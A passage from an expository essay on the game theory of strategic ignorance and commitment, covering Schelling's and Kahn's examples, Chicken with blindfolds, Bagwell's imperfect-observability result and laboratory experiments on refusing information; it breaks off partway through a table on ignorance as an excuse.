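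Schelling applies the same reasoning to soldiers facing a riot. They should be strangers to the crowd, keep moving, catch no one's eye and not blush at the jeers. The soldiers have to miss the crowd's threats, and the crowd has to see that they are missing them. Schelling thinks this may have helped the federal troops who enforced school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957. The local police understood the crowd much better, which made them easier to intimidate.

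Some threats also depend on the threatener learning whether the victim complied. Anyone who threatens a voter has to find out how that person voted, and the secret ballot prevents this. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to prove how they voted, an intimidator could demand the proof. In this case the victim hears the threat but is protected by the threatener's ignorance.

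In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who uses ignorance to attack (quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?*). The skilful Chicken player gets into the car drunk and throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everyone knows it. He wears very dark glasses and, once the car is going fast, throws out the steering wheel. Kahn called this class of tactics the "rationality of irrationality" (Wohlstetter 2010, in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts). It covers cases where someone gains a rational advantage from irrational conduct, or from others' expectation of it.

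The missing wheel shows the other driver what Kahn's player will do, and the glasses show that Kahn's player won't notice anything the other driver does. The other driver therefore has nothing to gain by throwing out a wheel in reply.

### What it takes for ignorance to protect

Ignorance deters a threat only if the other side knows about it. Schelling warns that a threatener who wrongly thinks the message will get through may make the threat, fail, and have to carry it out, which hurts both sides. In Chicken, suppose Column can't see but Row thinks it can. Row throws out the steering wheel and expects Column to swerve, but Column, unaware of this, may drive straight into Row. Row's mistake is the opposite of the one in the hidden camera case, where it doesn't know that Column can see.

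Ignorance also has to come before the other side commits. It does no good, in Schelling's words, to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat". Once Row's wheel is gone, a blindfold can only hurt Column. Likewise, the second player in the demand game would have to settle on 5 before the first player demanded 9.

Staying ignorant is the hardest requirement. Suppose Column puts on a blindfold in plain view and intends to go straight, and Row knows this. Column could still lift the blindfold just before the cars meet. The table shows what each driver would get, with Row's payoff first.

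| | Column keeps the blindfold on | Column peeks |
|---|---|---|
| Row throws out the wheel | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row swerves | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

Once Row has moved, peeking never leaves Column worse off, and it saves Column from a crash if Row has thrown out the wheel. Good's theorem applies here because Column's peek can't change what Row did. But Row can also see that Column will be tempted to peek. If Row is sure that the blindfold will stay on, Row swerves and Column gets 4. If Row expects Column to peek, Row throws out the wheel and Column gets 1, the same as with no blindfold.

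The blindfold can protect Column even if Row isn't certain that Column won't peek. If the chance that Column peeks is r, throwing out the wheel is worth 4r to Row and swerving is worth 1. Row therefore throws out the wheel if r is more than a quarter, so the blindfold protects Column only if Row is at least 75% confident that Column won't peek.

This figure depends on what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the threatener gains g when a threat gets through and loses l when it doesn't, compared with making no threat, the threat is worth making when its chance of getting through is more than l/(g + l). In Chicken, g is 3 and l is 1, so the threshold is 25%. For a racketeer who wants $100 and runs a risk worth $10 by smashing a window, it is 10/110, or about 9%, so he will still threaten a shopkeeper who is merely hard to find. Ignorance protects better against threats that would hurt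 the threatener more to carry out.

Column can take off a blindfold at any time but can't unlearn what a glance reveals. As Schelling puts it, no player can "persuasively commit himself to forget something". One remedy is to have a mediator compare the two sides' offers and report only whether they are compatible, so that neither side learns what the other offered. Schelling adds that a computing machine could do the same job.

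### Two drivers in blindfolds

Refusing to look seems to offer a way out of the race that *The Commitment Races problem* describes. One reader objected to Kokotajlo that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and that the other side can simply refuse to learn. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither can see whether the other still has a steering wheel, so neither has any reason to throw out their own.

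The payoffs partly support the objection. If Column can't see, throwing out the wheel is just a way for Row to go straight, and it can't change what Column does. The two are back in the original game, with its three equilibria. This helps Column, because Row can no longer be sure of getting 4. But the equilibrium in which Row goes straight and Column swerves remains, so the blindfold doesn't guarantee Column more than 1.

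Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold stops Column from seeing Row, but Row can still see Column, which is all that Column's commitment requires. By putting on the blindfold, Column commits itself to acting on its prior (the probabilities it held before learning anything further), hoping that Row will notice and adapt. Declining to simulate another agent can work the same way.

What a blindfolded driver does therefore depends on that prior. If Column thinks that Row will go straight with probability p, swerving is worth 3 − 2p to Column and going straight is worth 4 − 4p. Going straight is better whenever p is less than a half. Suppose that both drivers wear blindfolds and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will go straight. Each expects 2.8 from going straight and 2.4 from swerving, so both go straight and crash, even though neither has removed the steering wheel. Each calculated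 correctly but underestimated the chance that the other would go straight.

The reader also proposed combining the blindfold with a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. The driver couldn't see a missing steering wheel but might still avoid a crash. Kokotajlo answered that this device loses to a plain blindfold. The reader disagreed, because a driver with only a blindfold has only a prior to go on, and forgoing the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it.

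Each of them is right about some cases. Suppose a driver with a scanner waits until the last moment, then goes straight if the scanner has beeped and swerves if it hasn't. This driver gets 4 against a blindfolded driver whose prior favours swerving, and 1 against one whose prior favours going straight. But anyone who knows that the other car has a scanner should go straight, since its driver will then swerve. So, like the camera in Row's car, the scanner helps its owner if it is secret but hurts them if the other driver knows about it.

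If both drivers rely on scanners, neither swerves early, so both swerve at the last moment and get 3 each. If only one relies on a scanner, that driver gets 1 and the other, who drives straight on without listening, gets 4. If both drive straight on without listening, they crash and get 0. These are the payoffs of Chicken, with "listen" in place of "swerve". Instead of racing to throw out their steering wheels, the drivers now have a reason to race to be the one who visibly goes without a scanner. This supports Kokotajlo's view that the game is still a commitment race when blindfolds and scanners are available.

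It might seem safer to throw out the wheel only if the other driver hasn't done so. But a driver has to look in order to follow that rule, so the other driver can still win by committing first. (Parfit's threat-ignorer, who goes straight even after seeing the missing wheel, doesn't need a blindfold at all.)

Schelling describes an opposing effect. People who recognise that both sides might commit at once are less willing to commit, and how much less depends on how bad the crash is. Suppose that the two drivers decide at the same moment whether to commit, and that if neither does, they play the equilibrium in which each randomises, which is worth 2 to each. If the other driver commits with probability c, committing is worth 4(1 − c) and holding back is worth c + 2(1 − c). Committing is better unless c is at least two-thirds, so the danger of a crash deters only a driver who is fairly sure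 that the other is about to commit. If a crash were worth minus 10 to each driver instead of 0, a chance of about one in ten that the other would commit would be enough to deter them.

### When knowing too much weakens a threat

Ignorance can also make a player's own threats more credible. Schelling notes that a business that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency makes itself unavailable to hear its debtors' pleas. Debtors know that a creditor who never hears about a sick child or a broken boiler has fewer reasons to relent.

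*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) develops a formal argument of this kind about a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it. It shows that if information about the agent's performance becomes cheaper, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats. Cheaper information can therefore be counterproductive, because it weakens the agent's incentives.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A firm hires a salesperson for a year, after which it can keep or replace them.

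- Half of all salespeople are able, and at first nobody knows who they are, including the salespeople themselves.
- An able salesperson who works hard makes a big sale three times in four. Nobody else ever makes one.
- The sale is worth 8 to the firm. In the second year, an able salesperson is worth 10, an unable one is worth nothing, and a replacement is worth 6.
- Working hard costs the salesperson 2, and keeping the job is worth 8 to them.

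Suppose the firm sees only whether there was a sale. If salespeople work hard, someone who fails has a one in five chance of being able. Keeping that person is worth 2 on average, while a replacement is worth 6, so the firm dismisses anyone who fails. A salesperson who slacks is sure to lose the job, and one who works hard has a three in eight chance of keeping it. That chance is worth 3 to the salesperson and the effort is a loss of only 2, so the salesperson works hard.

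Now suppose the firm can pay 0.5 to find out whether a salesperson who failed is able. Even if everyone works hard, one failure in five comes from an able person who had bad luck, and the firm gains 4 by keeping that person. An inquiry is therefore worth at least 0.8 on average, and the firm holds one after every failure. Able salespeople then keep their jobs and unable ones lose them, however hard they worked, so nobody has a reason to work hard.

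| Cost of an inquiry | Does the salesperson work hard? | Firm expects | Salesperson expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (never worth paying) | Yes | 10.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | No | 7.5 | 4 |

The inquiry costs the firm 0.5 and improves its choice of whom to keep by 0.5, so the two cancel out. The firm is worse off by 3 because it has lost its chance of the sale.

The firm could try to restore the threat by writing into the contract that it will dismiss everyone who fails. But once it discovers that one of those people is able, dismissal would leave the firm worse off by 4 and the salesperson by 8, so both would want to drop the clause. Crémer points out that better information makes a promise not to renegotiate less credible. Promising not to hold an inquiry doesn't help either because, as with Column's promise not to peek, the firm would gain by breaking it after a failure, unless the inquiry is expensive.

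Crémer briefly applies the idea to the theory of the firm, which covers, among other things, why companies do some work themselves and buy in the rest. The sales example suggests that one possible reason to buy work in is that an outside supplier may put in more effort than an internal department, because the company can check only the department's excuses.

Knowledge can also force someone to be harsher than they would like. Schelling describes a policeman directing traffic who sees a driver knowingly disobey his signals. To protect the police force's reputation, the policeman has to leave more pressing work and go after the driver, so he would prefer not to have seen the violation. Drivers also have a reason not to look at the policeman. A driver who disobeys a signal he hasn't seen may seem merely stupid, so the policeman has little incentive to write a ticket.

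People can sometimes be more willing to reveal information when the other side keeps its distance. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, shows that cutting the flow of information between a principal and an agent can strengthen the agent's incentives to reveal what it privately knows. Economists use "moral hazard" for problems like the salesperson's hidden slacking. Governments have run into a related problem with income statistics. People have a reason to lie if they expect the tax office to see their answers, so governments look for ways to guarantee that the statistical agency won't pass them on. Schelling notes that companies will even give their trade secrets to a statistical bureau if it is committed to destroying the individual figures after working out the averages.

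## What if a commitment is hard to see or costly to check?

Column has so far been able to see Row's missing steering wheel clearly and at no cost. Many commitments are harder to see. A firm may have only rumours about how much its rival is producing, and a driver at dusk may mistake a raised hand for a thrown wheel. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the follower sees that move perfectly. Bagwell kept the first assumption and dropped the second. The basic finding was that even a slight error in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

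### One wrong report in a hundred

The small quantity game, in which the leader makes 4 or 6 units and the follower makes 4 or 3, shows how this happens. If the follower sees the leader's output perfectly, the leader makes 6 and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9. If the follower sees nothing, both firms make 4 and earn 16 each. Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's output that is wrong one time in a hundred, and both firms know this. Is there an equilibrium in which the leader always makes 6?

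1. In such an equilibrium, the follower would be certain that the leader makes 6.
2. After a report of "6", the follower would make 3.
3. After a report of "4", the follower would still be certain that the leader had made 6. It would put the report down to error and make 3 again.
4. The leader would foresee that the follower makes 3 whatever the report. Against 3, the leader earns 20 by making 4 and only 18 by making 6, so it would secretly make 4.

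So the follower's certainty would be wrong, and no such equilibrium exists. If the follower is instead certain that the leader makes 4, it ignores any report of "6" and makes 4 itself. The leader then earns 16 by making 4 and 12 by making 6, so it makes 4. This is the game's only pure equilibrium (one in which neither firm randomises), and the outcome is the same as if the follower had no report.

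An error rate of one in a million would have the same effect, because a follower who is already certain what the leader made won't be swayed by a report that could be wrong. With perfect reports, step 3 fails, since a report of "4" proves that the leader made 4. The follower earns 16 with slightly faulty reports and only 9 with perfect ones.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain that Bagwell's result covers more than this example. If the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's moves, the pure equilibria when observation is faulty are exactly those of the game in which both players move at once.

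### An equilibrium close to the leader's full advantage

The restriction to pure equilibria matters a great deal. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the leader keeps nearly the full advantage when errors are rare. They saw no good reason to exclude this equilibrium.

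With an error rate of 10%, the leader in this equilibrium makes 6 nine times in ten and 4 the rest of the time. A report of "4" is then as likely to be true (0.1 × 0.9) as false (0.9 × 0.1). If the follower responds by making 4, it earns 16 when the report is true and 8 when it is false. If it makes 3, it earns 15 or 9. Both choices average 12, so it is willing to randomise, and it makes 3 a third of the time and 4 otherwise. After a report of "6", which is almost certainly true, it always makes 3.

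The leader must also be willing to randomise, and it is, because making 6 and making 4 both earn it 17.6 on average. If it makes 6, the follower makes 3 with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.93. If it makes 4, the follower makes 3 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓, or 0.4.

If reports are wrong with probability ε, the leader makes 6 with probability 1 − ε, and the follower responds to a report of "4" by making 3 with probability (1 − 5ε)/(2 − 5ε). The leader's average profit approaches 18 as errors become rarer, and is 17.97 when the error rate is 1%. If reports are wrong more than one time in five, making 6 is never the leader's best choice, and only the pure equilibrium remains.

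In a third equilibrium, the leader makes 6 with only 10% probability, and the follower responds to a report of "6" by making 3 with 80% probability.

| Equilibrium with 10% errors | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader always makes 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Leader makes 6 one time in ten | 16.32 | 15.2 |
| Leader makes 6 nine times in ten | 17.6 | 9.6 |

The leader therefore keeps most of its advantage or none of it, depending on which equilibrium the firms play. Van Damme and Hurkens favour the one that is best for the leader. They select it by combining elements of a theory by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with elements of a later one by Harsanyi alone. Both are theories of equilibrium selection, which is the study of which of several equilibria rational players would expect of each other. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in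 n-Player Games*, found a similar result for games with more players. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome of the error-free game has equilibria close to it when errors are small.

A weakness of the mixed equilibrium is that the follower could ignore its reports, make 3 every time and still earn 9.6, whereas in the pure equilibrium each firm would lose by doing anything else. If the follower did ignore its reports, the leader would switch to 4. The leader's advantage therefore depends on the follower using reports that don't increase its profit.

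Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, used several mathematical models in which successful strategies become more common to study which equilibrium large groups of players would reach by trial and error. In nearly all of these models, players can end up at the equilibrium without commitment, and in typical cases that is the only long-run result, however small the error in observing the leader's move. With an error rate of 1%, a population of more than 100 players who occasionally experiment at random will spend almost all its time there. Only one model reliably leads to the leader's preferred equilibrium when errors are rare. It assumes players know exactly how common each strategy is on the other side, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic. However, experienced players in Huck and Müller's laboratory moved towards the leader's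 preferred outcome.

### Trusting a prediction more than a report

Bagwell's argument works only if the follower trusts its own prediction more than the reports it receives. In the quantity game, the follower dismisses a report of "4" only if it already thought the leader was less likely to make 4 than the report was to be wrong. If reports are 99% accurate, the follower has to be more than 99% sure of the leader's output before reading the report.

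Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, doubt that people are ever so sure. A second mover will usually be somewhat uncertain about the first mover's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Information about the first mover's choice is then worth something to the second mover, and the first mover can gain from committing.

A little uncertainty can reverse Bagwell's result. Suppose 2% of leaders always make 4 because their factories are too small to make more, another 2% have signed contracts to make 6, and reports are wrong 1% of the time. Whatever the other 96% do, any report is more likely to be true than false, so the follower believes it. A leader that is free to choose earns 17.94 by making 6 and 16.04 by making 4, so it makes 6. The game has no other equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag mention a similar result by Adolph (1996), in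 which commitment is valuable again because players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices.

So the error rate matters less than how it compares with the follower's doubts about the leader. A follower who knows the leader very well has more reason to dismiss a surprising report as an error than one dealing with a stranger.

### Paying to look

Some commitments are easy to read but take effort to check. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004), the follower must pay to see the leader's choice. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary of the result, any cost, however small, removes the whole value of commitment in pure equilibria. A follower that is certain the leader will make 6 makes 3 without paying to look, so the leader does better by making 4.

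Mixed equilibria again give a different result. In the small quantity game, suppose looking costs 0.1 and the leader produces 6 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise. A follower that doesn't look produces 3. Looking would gain it 1 when the leader has produced 4, so the average gain equals the cost and the follower is willing to look half the time. A leader that produces 6 earns 18 whether or not the follower looks. A leader that produces 4 earns 16 if the follower looks and 20 if it doesn't, which also averages 18.

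The leader therefore keeps its entire advantage, as it does whenever looking costs less than 0.5. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader gets only 16, as it does in the pure equilibrium. When looking costs more than 0.5, the follower never looks.

This result depends on the leader having only two outputs to choose from. If it can make any amount, its profit rises to a single peak and then falls as its output increases, whatever the chance that the follower looks. The leader then has one best output and no reason to randomise. The follower can work out that output, so it won't pay to look, and both firms make 4. Morgan and Várdy (2013) show that in many standard games, a small cost of looking leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all.

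The result also covers firms that compete on price, where the follower has more to lose. In the earlier price game, a follower that openly watched the leader earned 25, compared with 16 when the firms chose at the same time. A small charge for looking removes that gain. The leader would raise its price to 6 only if it expected the follower to check, and a follower that was sure the price would be 6 wouldn't pay to check.

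Morgan and Várdy found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. One of their models is quantal-response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The follower then can't be sure what the leader has done, so it has a reason to look.

Luck may also keep the follower from predicting what it would see. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compare a contest, in which the follower can pay to see how hard the leader tried, with a tournament, in which it can pay to see how well the leader's effort turned out. A cost of looking destroys the value of commitment in the contest, but in the tournament commitment keeps its value if the cost is small enough.

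### Information that is always right but doesn't always come

A source that sometimes gives no answer undermines commitment less than one that sometimes gives a wrong answer. Suppose the follower in the quantity game either sees the leader's output perfectly or sees nothing, and knows which has happened. It then can't dismiss an output it sees as an error. If the leader is supposed to make 6 but makes 4, it earns 20 when the follower sees nothing and 16 when the follower sees the 4. Cheating isn't profitable if the follower sees at least half the time, so the leader can commit to 6 in a pure equilibrium. If the follower sees more than two-thirds of the time, this is the only equilibrium. The leader can therefore commit even if the follower misses a quarter of its moves, whereas one false report in a million rules out commitment in pure strategies.

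Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, let one player pay a seller, called an oracle, for information about the other player's actual choice. The oracle either reveals the choice or stays silent, and a higher payment buys a higher chance of an answer. They compare this to a firm that hires spies to steal a competitor's files. The spies may come back with nothing, but any files they bring are probably genuine.

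Every pure equilibrium of the original game provably survives when a player can buy answers from an oracle. The player buys nothing, because it already knows what the oracle would tell it. If the other player randomises, the buyer can gain from an answer, but the other player knows that the oracle exists and may change its behaviour.

One of their games is like guessing which hand holds a coin, except that the hider can also refuse to play. If the guess is correct, the guesser gets 4 and the hider loses 1. If it is wrong, the guesser gets nothing and the hider gets 2. If the hider refuses, both get nothing. Without an oracle, the hider plays and picks a hand at random, so the guesser expects 2 and the hider expects 0.5. If the guesser always sees the coin, the hider refuses and both get nothing.

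Between these extremes, the result depends on the price. The hider keeps playing as long as the oracle answers less than a third of the time. The table uses one of Young and Belmonte's price schedules, in which doubling the chance of an answer quadruples the price.

| Price of a one in three chance of an answer | Chance the guesser buys | How often the hider plays | Guesser expects, after paying |
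|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 10% | Always | 2.10 |
| 0.33 | 33% | Always | 2.33 |
| 0.11 | 33% | 33% | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 3% | 0.08 |

The guesser does best when information is fairly expensive. Once the price of a one in three chance falls below about 0.29, the guesser would be better off without the oracle. The hider never finds out how much the guesser paid, but it knows the price and can predict that the guesser will be tempted to buy. It therefore stays in the game only often enough that spending more isn't worthwhile for the guesser. The guesser would like to promise to buy less, but it has the same trouble making its promise believable that Crémer's firm had when promising not to hold cheap inquiries.

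### Should Row still hurry?

Faulty observation affects Chicken differently from the quantity game. In the quantity game, a leader has no reason to make 6 if nobody can see its choice. But in Chicken, it is an equilibrium for Row to go straight and Column to swerve even if neither can see the other. By Bagwell's theorem, that equilibrium survives when Column might misread what Row has done. So does the opposite equilibrium, in which Row swerves and Column goes straight. There, Column goes straight even if it seems to see Row's steering wheel fly out of the window, because it is certain that it has misread what happened. Row may still get 4, but it can no longer be sure of forcing Column to swerve.

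When Row throws out the wheel, it gambles that Column will believe what it sees. If Column would otherwise go straight, the gamble is worthwhile when the chance of being believed is more than a quarter, the same threshold as for a blindfolded Column who might peek. If a crash were worth minus 10 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to about 79%. Poor visibility therefore weakens the case for racing to commit, especially when a failed threat would be disastrous.

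Column's blindfold can also be more convincing if peeking lowers Column's payoff. When peeking was free, Column had no reason to keep the blindfold on, and Row could exploit that. Now suppose a peek lowers Column's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because Column has to take a hand off the controls. If Column is going straight and is sure that Row will swerve, it has nothing to gain by peeking. Row realizes this and expects a crash if it throws out the wheel, so it swerves and Column gets 4.

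But if Column is sure that Row has thrown out the wheel, it swerves without peeking and Row gets 4. Either expectation can sustain itself, and neither the payoffs nor the small cost of peeking determines which one the drivers will hold. Row can't settle the outcome just by moving first, since Column may never check what Row did.

Row therefore has a reason to commit early and to make its commitment conspicuous and easy to check. These aims can conflict if a clear demonstration takes time to prepare. Two computer programs that could read each other's code might avoid much of this difficulty, because each could inspect the other's commitments directly.

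## Do people choose ignorance when it pays?

Game theory predicts that people will sometimes turn down free information, or prefer rules that keep everyone uninformed. Economists have tested this by having volunteers bid or bargain over small sums of real money.

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, used an auction in which information hurts both bidders. They recruited 124 people at the University of California, Berkeley, and report results for the 105 who completed the auctions. In each of ten rounds, bidders faced a new opponent and learned their own valuation of a work of art. The higher bidder won, paid their own bid and kept the difference between their valuation and the bid. Under one set of rules, both bidders saw both valuations and knew that the other did too, while under the other set, each saw only their own.

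The two valuations were usually close. In the first round, they were 65 and 63. If both bidders know this, the weaker one may bid almost 63, so the stronger one has to bid about 63 to win and earns only 2. Bidders who don't know how close their rival is can try a much lower bid. As theory predicts, those without the information earned more, with an average of $8.04 against $5.91. (A bidder who values the item far more than the rival does would gain by knowing it, so the result depends on the valuations being similar.)

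The informed bidders still earned more than the $2.85 average that theory predicts for these valuations. Their profits moved closer to the predictions with practice, and in the last round they averaged $4.08 against a predicted $2. Bidders without the information made $9.73 in that round.

Before the bidding started, everyone said which rules they preferred. Jamison and Karlan describe the share who wanted to see both valuations as roughly half, but their table of profits lists 72 of the 105, so most people asked for the rules under which they would earn less.

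Jamison and Karlan suspected that these people disliked ambiguity, or unknown odds. They had already tested for this by offering a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One urn held 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other held an unknown mixture. Someone who still prefers the first urn when it holds only 45 or 40 red balls is giving up some chance of winning to avoid unknown odds.

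Each bidder also named an amount, up to $10, that getting their preferred rules was worth to them. The rules were then assigned at random. Bidders who got their preferred rules paid the amount they had named, and those who didn't received the amount they had named.

| Aversion to ambiguity in the urn test | Share who wanted to see both valuations | Average value they put on seeing them |
|---|---|---|
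| None | 50% | −$0.38 |
| Some | 72% | $2.45 |
| Most | 88% | $3.74 |

The dollar figures are rough. If the two sets of rules were equally likely, someone who named $4 was as likely to receive it as to pay it, so naming a higher figure didn't change their expected earnings. The figures are more useful for comparing groups, and the comparison supports the link with ambiguity. Jamison and Karlan also wonder whether some subjects had the simpler motive of wanting to think less, since people who tended to bid in multiples of 5 or 10 were keener to see both valuations.

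The first version of *When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2005) reports similar results from an earlier experiment with 246 students in Durban, South Africa. Bidders who saw only their own valuation earned 1.18 rand (about 15 US cents) more per round than those who saw both. After eight rounds, 116 of the 246 students (47%) asked to see both valuations in the next eight. The difference in profits disappeared in those later rounds, perhaps because people who had seen how close the valuations were kept bidding high.

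Of the students who tried both sets of rules, 62 had done better without the information, and 68% of them then said they preferred to play without it. Another 45 had done better with it, and 73% of them preferred to have it. The students seem to have judged each set of rules by how well they had done under it.

These auctions show that information can lower everyone's earnings and that many people don't foresee this. They don't test the effect of learning about commitments, because the information was about valuations. Both bidders also received it at the same time, so neither could gain an advantage by being the only one who refused to look.

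### Refusing to see a demand

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested commitments directly with a version of the demand game. In each round, a first mover and a second mover each demanded a share of 100 points. The 254 students, in Copenhagen, played 15 rounds each, always in the same role but with randomly drawn partners.

In the main version, the second mover began by deciding whether to see the first mover's demand. The decision was final, and the first mover learned of it before making a demand. Theory predicts that a second mover who looks will get at most 1 point, while one who refuses can expect 50 if both players treat an even split as the obvious solution.

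The share of second movers who refused to look rose from under 40% in the first round to more than 85% by the end. In another version, the first mover made a demand without knowing what the second mover had decided. Refusing had no strategic benefit in that version, and only 18% of second movers refused on average. The table shows average demands and earnings in both versions.

| Second mover's choice | Does the first mover know? | First mover demands | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
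|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to look | Yes | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Looks | Yes | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Refuses to look | No | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Looks | No | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second movers gained about 15 points by openly refusing to look at the first mover's demand, but lost about 12 if they refused secretly. In the secret case, first movers expected them to look and asked for about 60. The second movers, who hadn't seen that demand, asked for 49 on average, so the two demands often added up to more than 100. The results support Schelling's claim that ignorance protects a player only if the opponent knows about it.

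The players in the table chose whether to look, so those who looked may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Another version of the experiment helps with this problem because every second mover had to look. These second movers earned 34.6 points on average, still almost 12 fewer than players who openly refused to look.

The slow start suggests that people had to learn to refuse. Second movers were more likely to refuse if refusing had paid them well in earlier rounds. The share of refusals also rose over time in a way that past earnings didn't fully explain, and Poulsen and Roos attribute this to a better understanding of the game. The published version, *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010), concludes that subjects learn the best commitment "only after substantial time". By contrast, most second movers whose choice was secret looked from the first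 round, as they should have.

Learning may be slower in more complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which two firms chose when to set their output. A firm always did better by moving in the first period, but many subjects waited, and the number who waited fell only slowly. One possible reason is that these subjects also had to work out how the two outputs affected their profits, while the arithmetic in the demand game is trivial.

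A more recent experiment suggests that people can understand the value of ignorance about the world as well as about a rival's move. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed pairs of participants two games and asked each person whether they wanted to learn, for free, which one they would play. The other player was told of this choice before the game began. The players' interests agreed in both games, conflicted in both, or agreed in one and conflicted in the other. Participants recognised that turning down the information could make the other player more cooperative, and their refusals fitted the predictions for rational players. The same mechanism operates in Osborne's game, where Player 2 loses by openly learning the state of the world.

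### Do first movers press their advantage?

Looking at the other side's commitment is harmful only if the other side takes advantage of it. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) describes an experiment by Poulsen and Tan (2007) in which a proposer made an offer and a responder committed beforehand to the lowest offer they would accept. When proposers could find out this minimum for free before making their offer, responders set higher minimums than when proposers couldn't, so being able to look could leave proposers worse off. Proposers who looked offered exactly the minimum. About a third of the proposers who could look chose not to, and they offered half the money.

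In this game, the responder commits and the proposer adjusts. Responders asked for higher minimums once they knew that the proposer could see their commitment and adapt to it, as the four-step argument predicts.

In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) varied the chance, *w*, that a second mover would see the first mover's demand for a share of 100 points. Both players knew *w* in advance. Sixty people in Berlin, mostly economics or business students, played 60 rounds. If the second mover saw the demand, they could accept what was left or reject it, in which case both players got nothing. Otherwise, they made their own demand without knowing the first. Fischer and colleagues used Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection to predict that the first mover would demand 100/(2 − *w*).

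| Chance that the demand is seen | Predicted demand | Average demand | Rejections by those who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 0% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 1% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 22% |

First movers asked for more when the second mover was more likely to see their demand. But the average demand rose by only 8 points from the lowest chance of being seen to the highest, instead of the predicted 38. About 30% of first movers typically demanded 50 regardless of that chance.

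Second movers who didn't see the first mover's demand asked for more than the theory predicts. When the chance of seeing it was 90%, they asked for 45 points on average instead of the predicted 9. In 43% of those cases, the two demands added up to more than 100 and both players got nothing. First movers acted as though the second mover would probably see their demand and give way, but second movers who hadn't seen it still expected close to half.

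The advantage was much clearer in an experiment with two firms. Huck and Müller had 120 economics students in Berlin play a game like the small quantity game, to test Bagwell's result about faulty observation. If the leader committed to a high output and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 and the follower 2.40. If both played as they would when moving simultaneously, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. The students played five rounds in three groups of 40, each with 20 leaders. Reports of the leader's choice were always correct in one group, wrong 1% of the time in another, and wrong 10% of the time in the third.

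| Error rate | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that no leader will commit when reports can be wrong. The mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour predicts that 99% will commit when the error rate is 1%, and 90% when it is 10%. The first round with 10% errors gave some support to Bagwell's prediction, but leaders then moved towards the mixed equilibrium. According to Fischer and colleagues' summary of the published experiment, followers treated reports as accurate when error rates were small, and leaders soon learned to exploit this. Play settled on the outcome without commitment only when errors were frequent.

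So these followers treated a fairly reliable report as though it were true, whereas in Bagwell's argument, followers dismiss a report that contradicts what they expect. For a leader facing ordinary people, a small risk of being misread is therefore a weaker reason not to commit than the pure-strategy equilibrium implies.

Oddly, more leaders ended up committing when 1% of reports were wrong than when none were. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom. Students with perfect reports understood the game after two rounds, and some then seemed to choose the less profitable output for variety, while the errors kept the other students interested.

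Reports that were always accurate but sometimes failed to arrive also had roughly the effect that theory predicts. Fischer and colleagues describe an experiment by Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2001) in which followers saw either the leader's exact output or nothing. The leader's advantage was greater when followers were more likely to see the output.

### Ignorance as an excuse

Ignorance can also help a player by making a selfish offer look innocent. Conrads and Irlenbusch tested this with 592 participants in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer chose between two options, one paying the proposer €6 and the other €4. A coin toss decided how much the responder would get. The responder could accept or reject the proposer's choice, and if the responder rejected it, both got nothing.

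| | Proposer gets | Responder gets if interests conflict | Responder gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | €6 | €1 | €5 |
| Second option | €4 | €5 | €1 |

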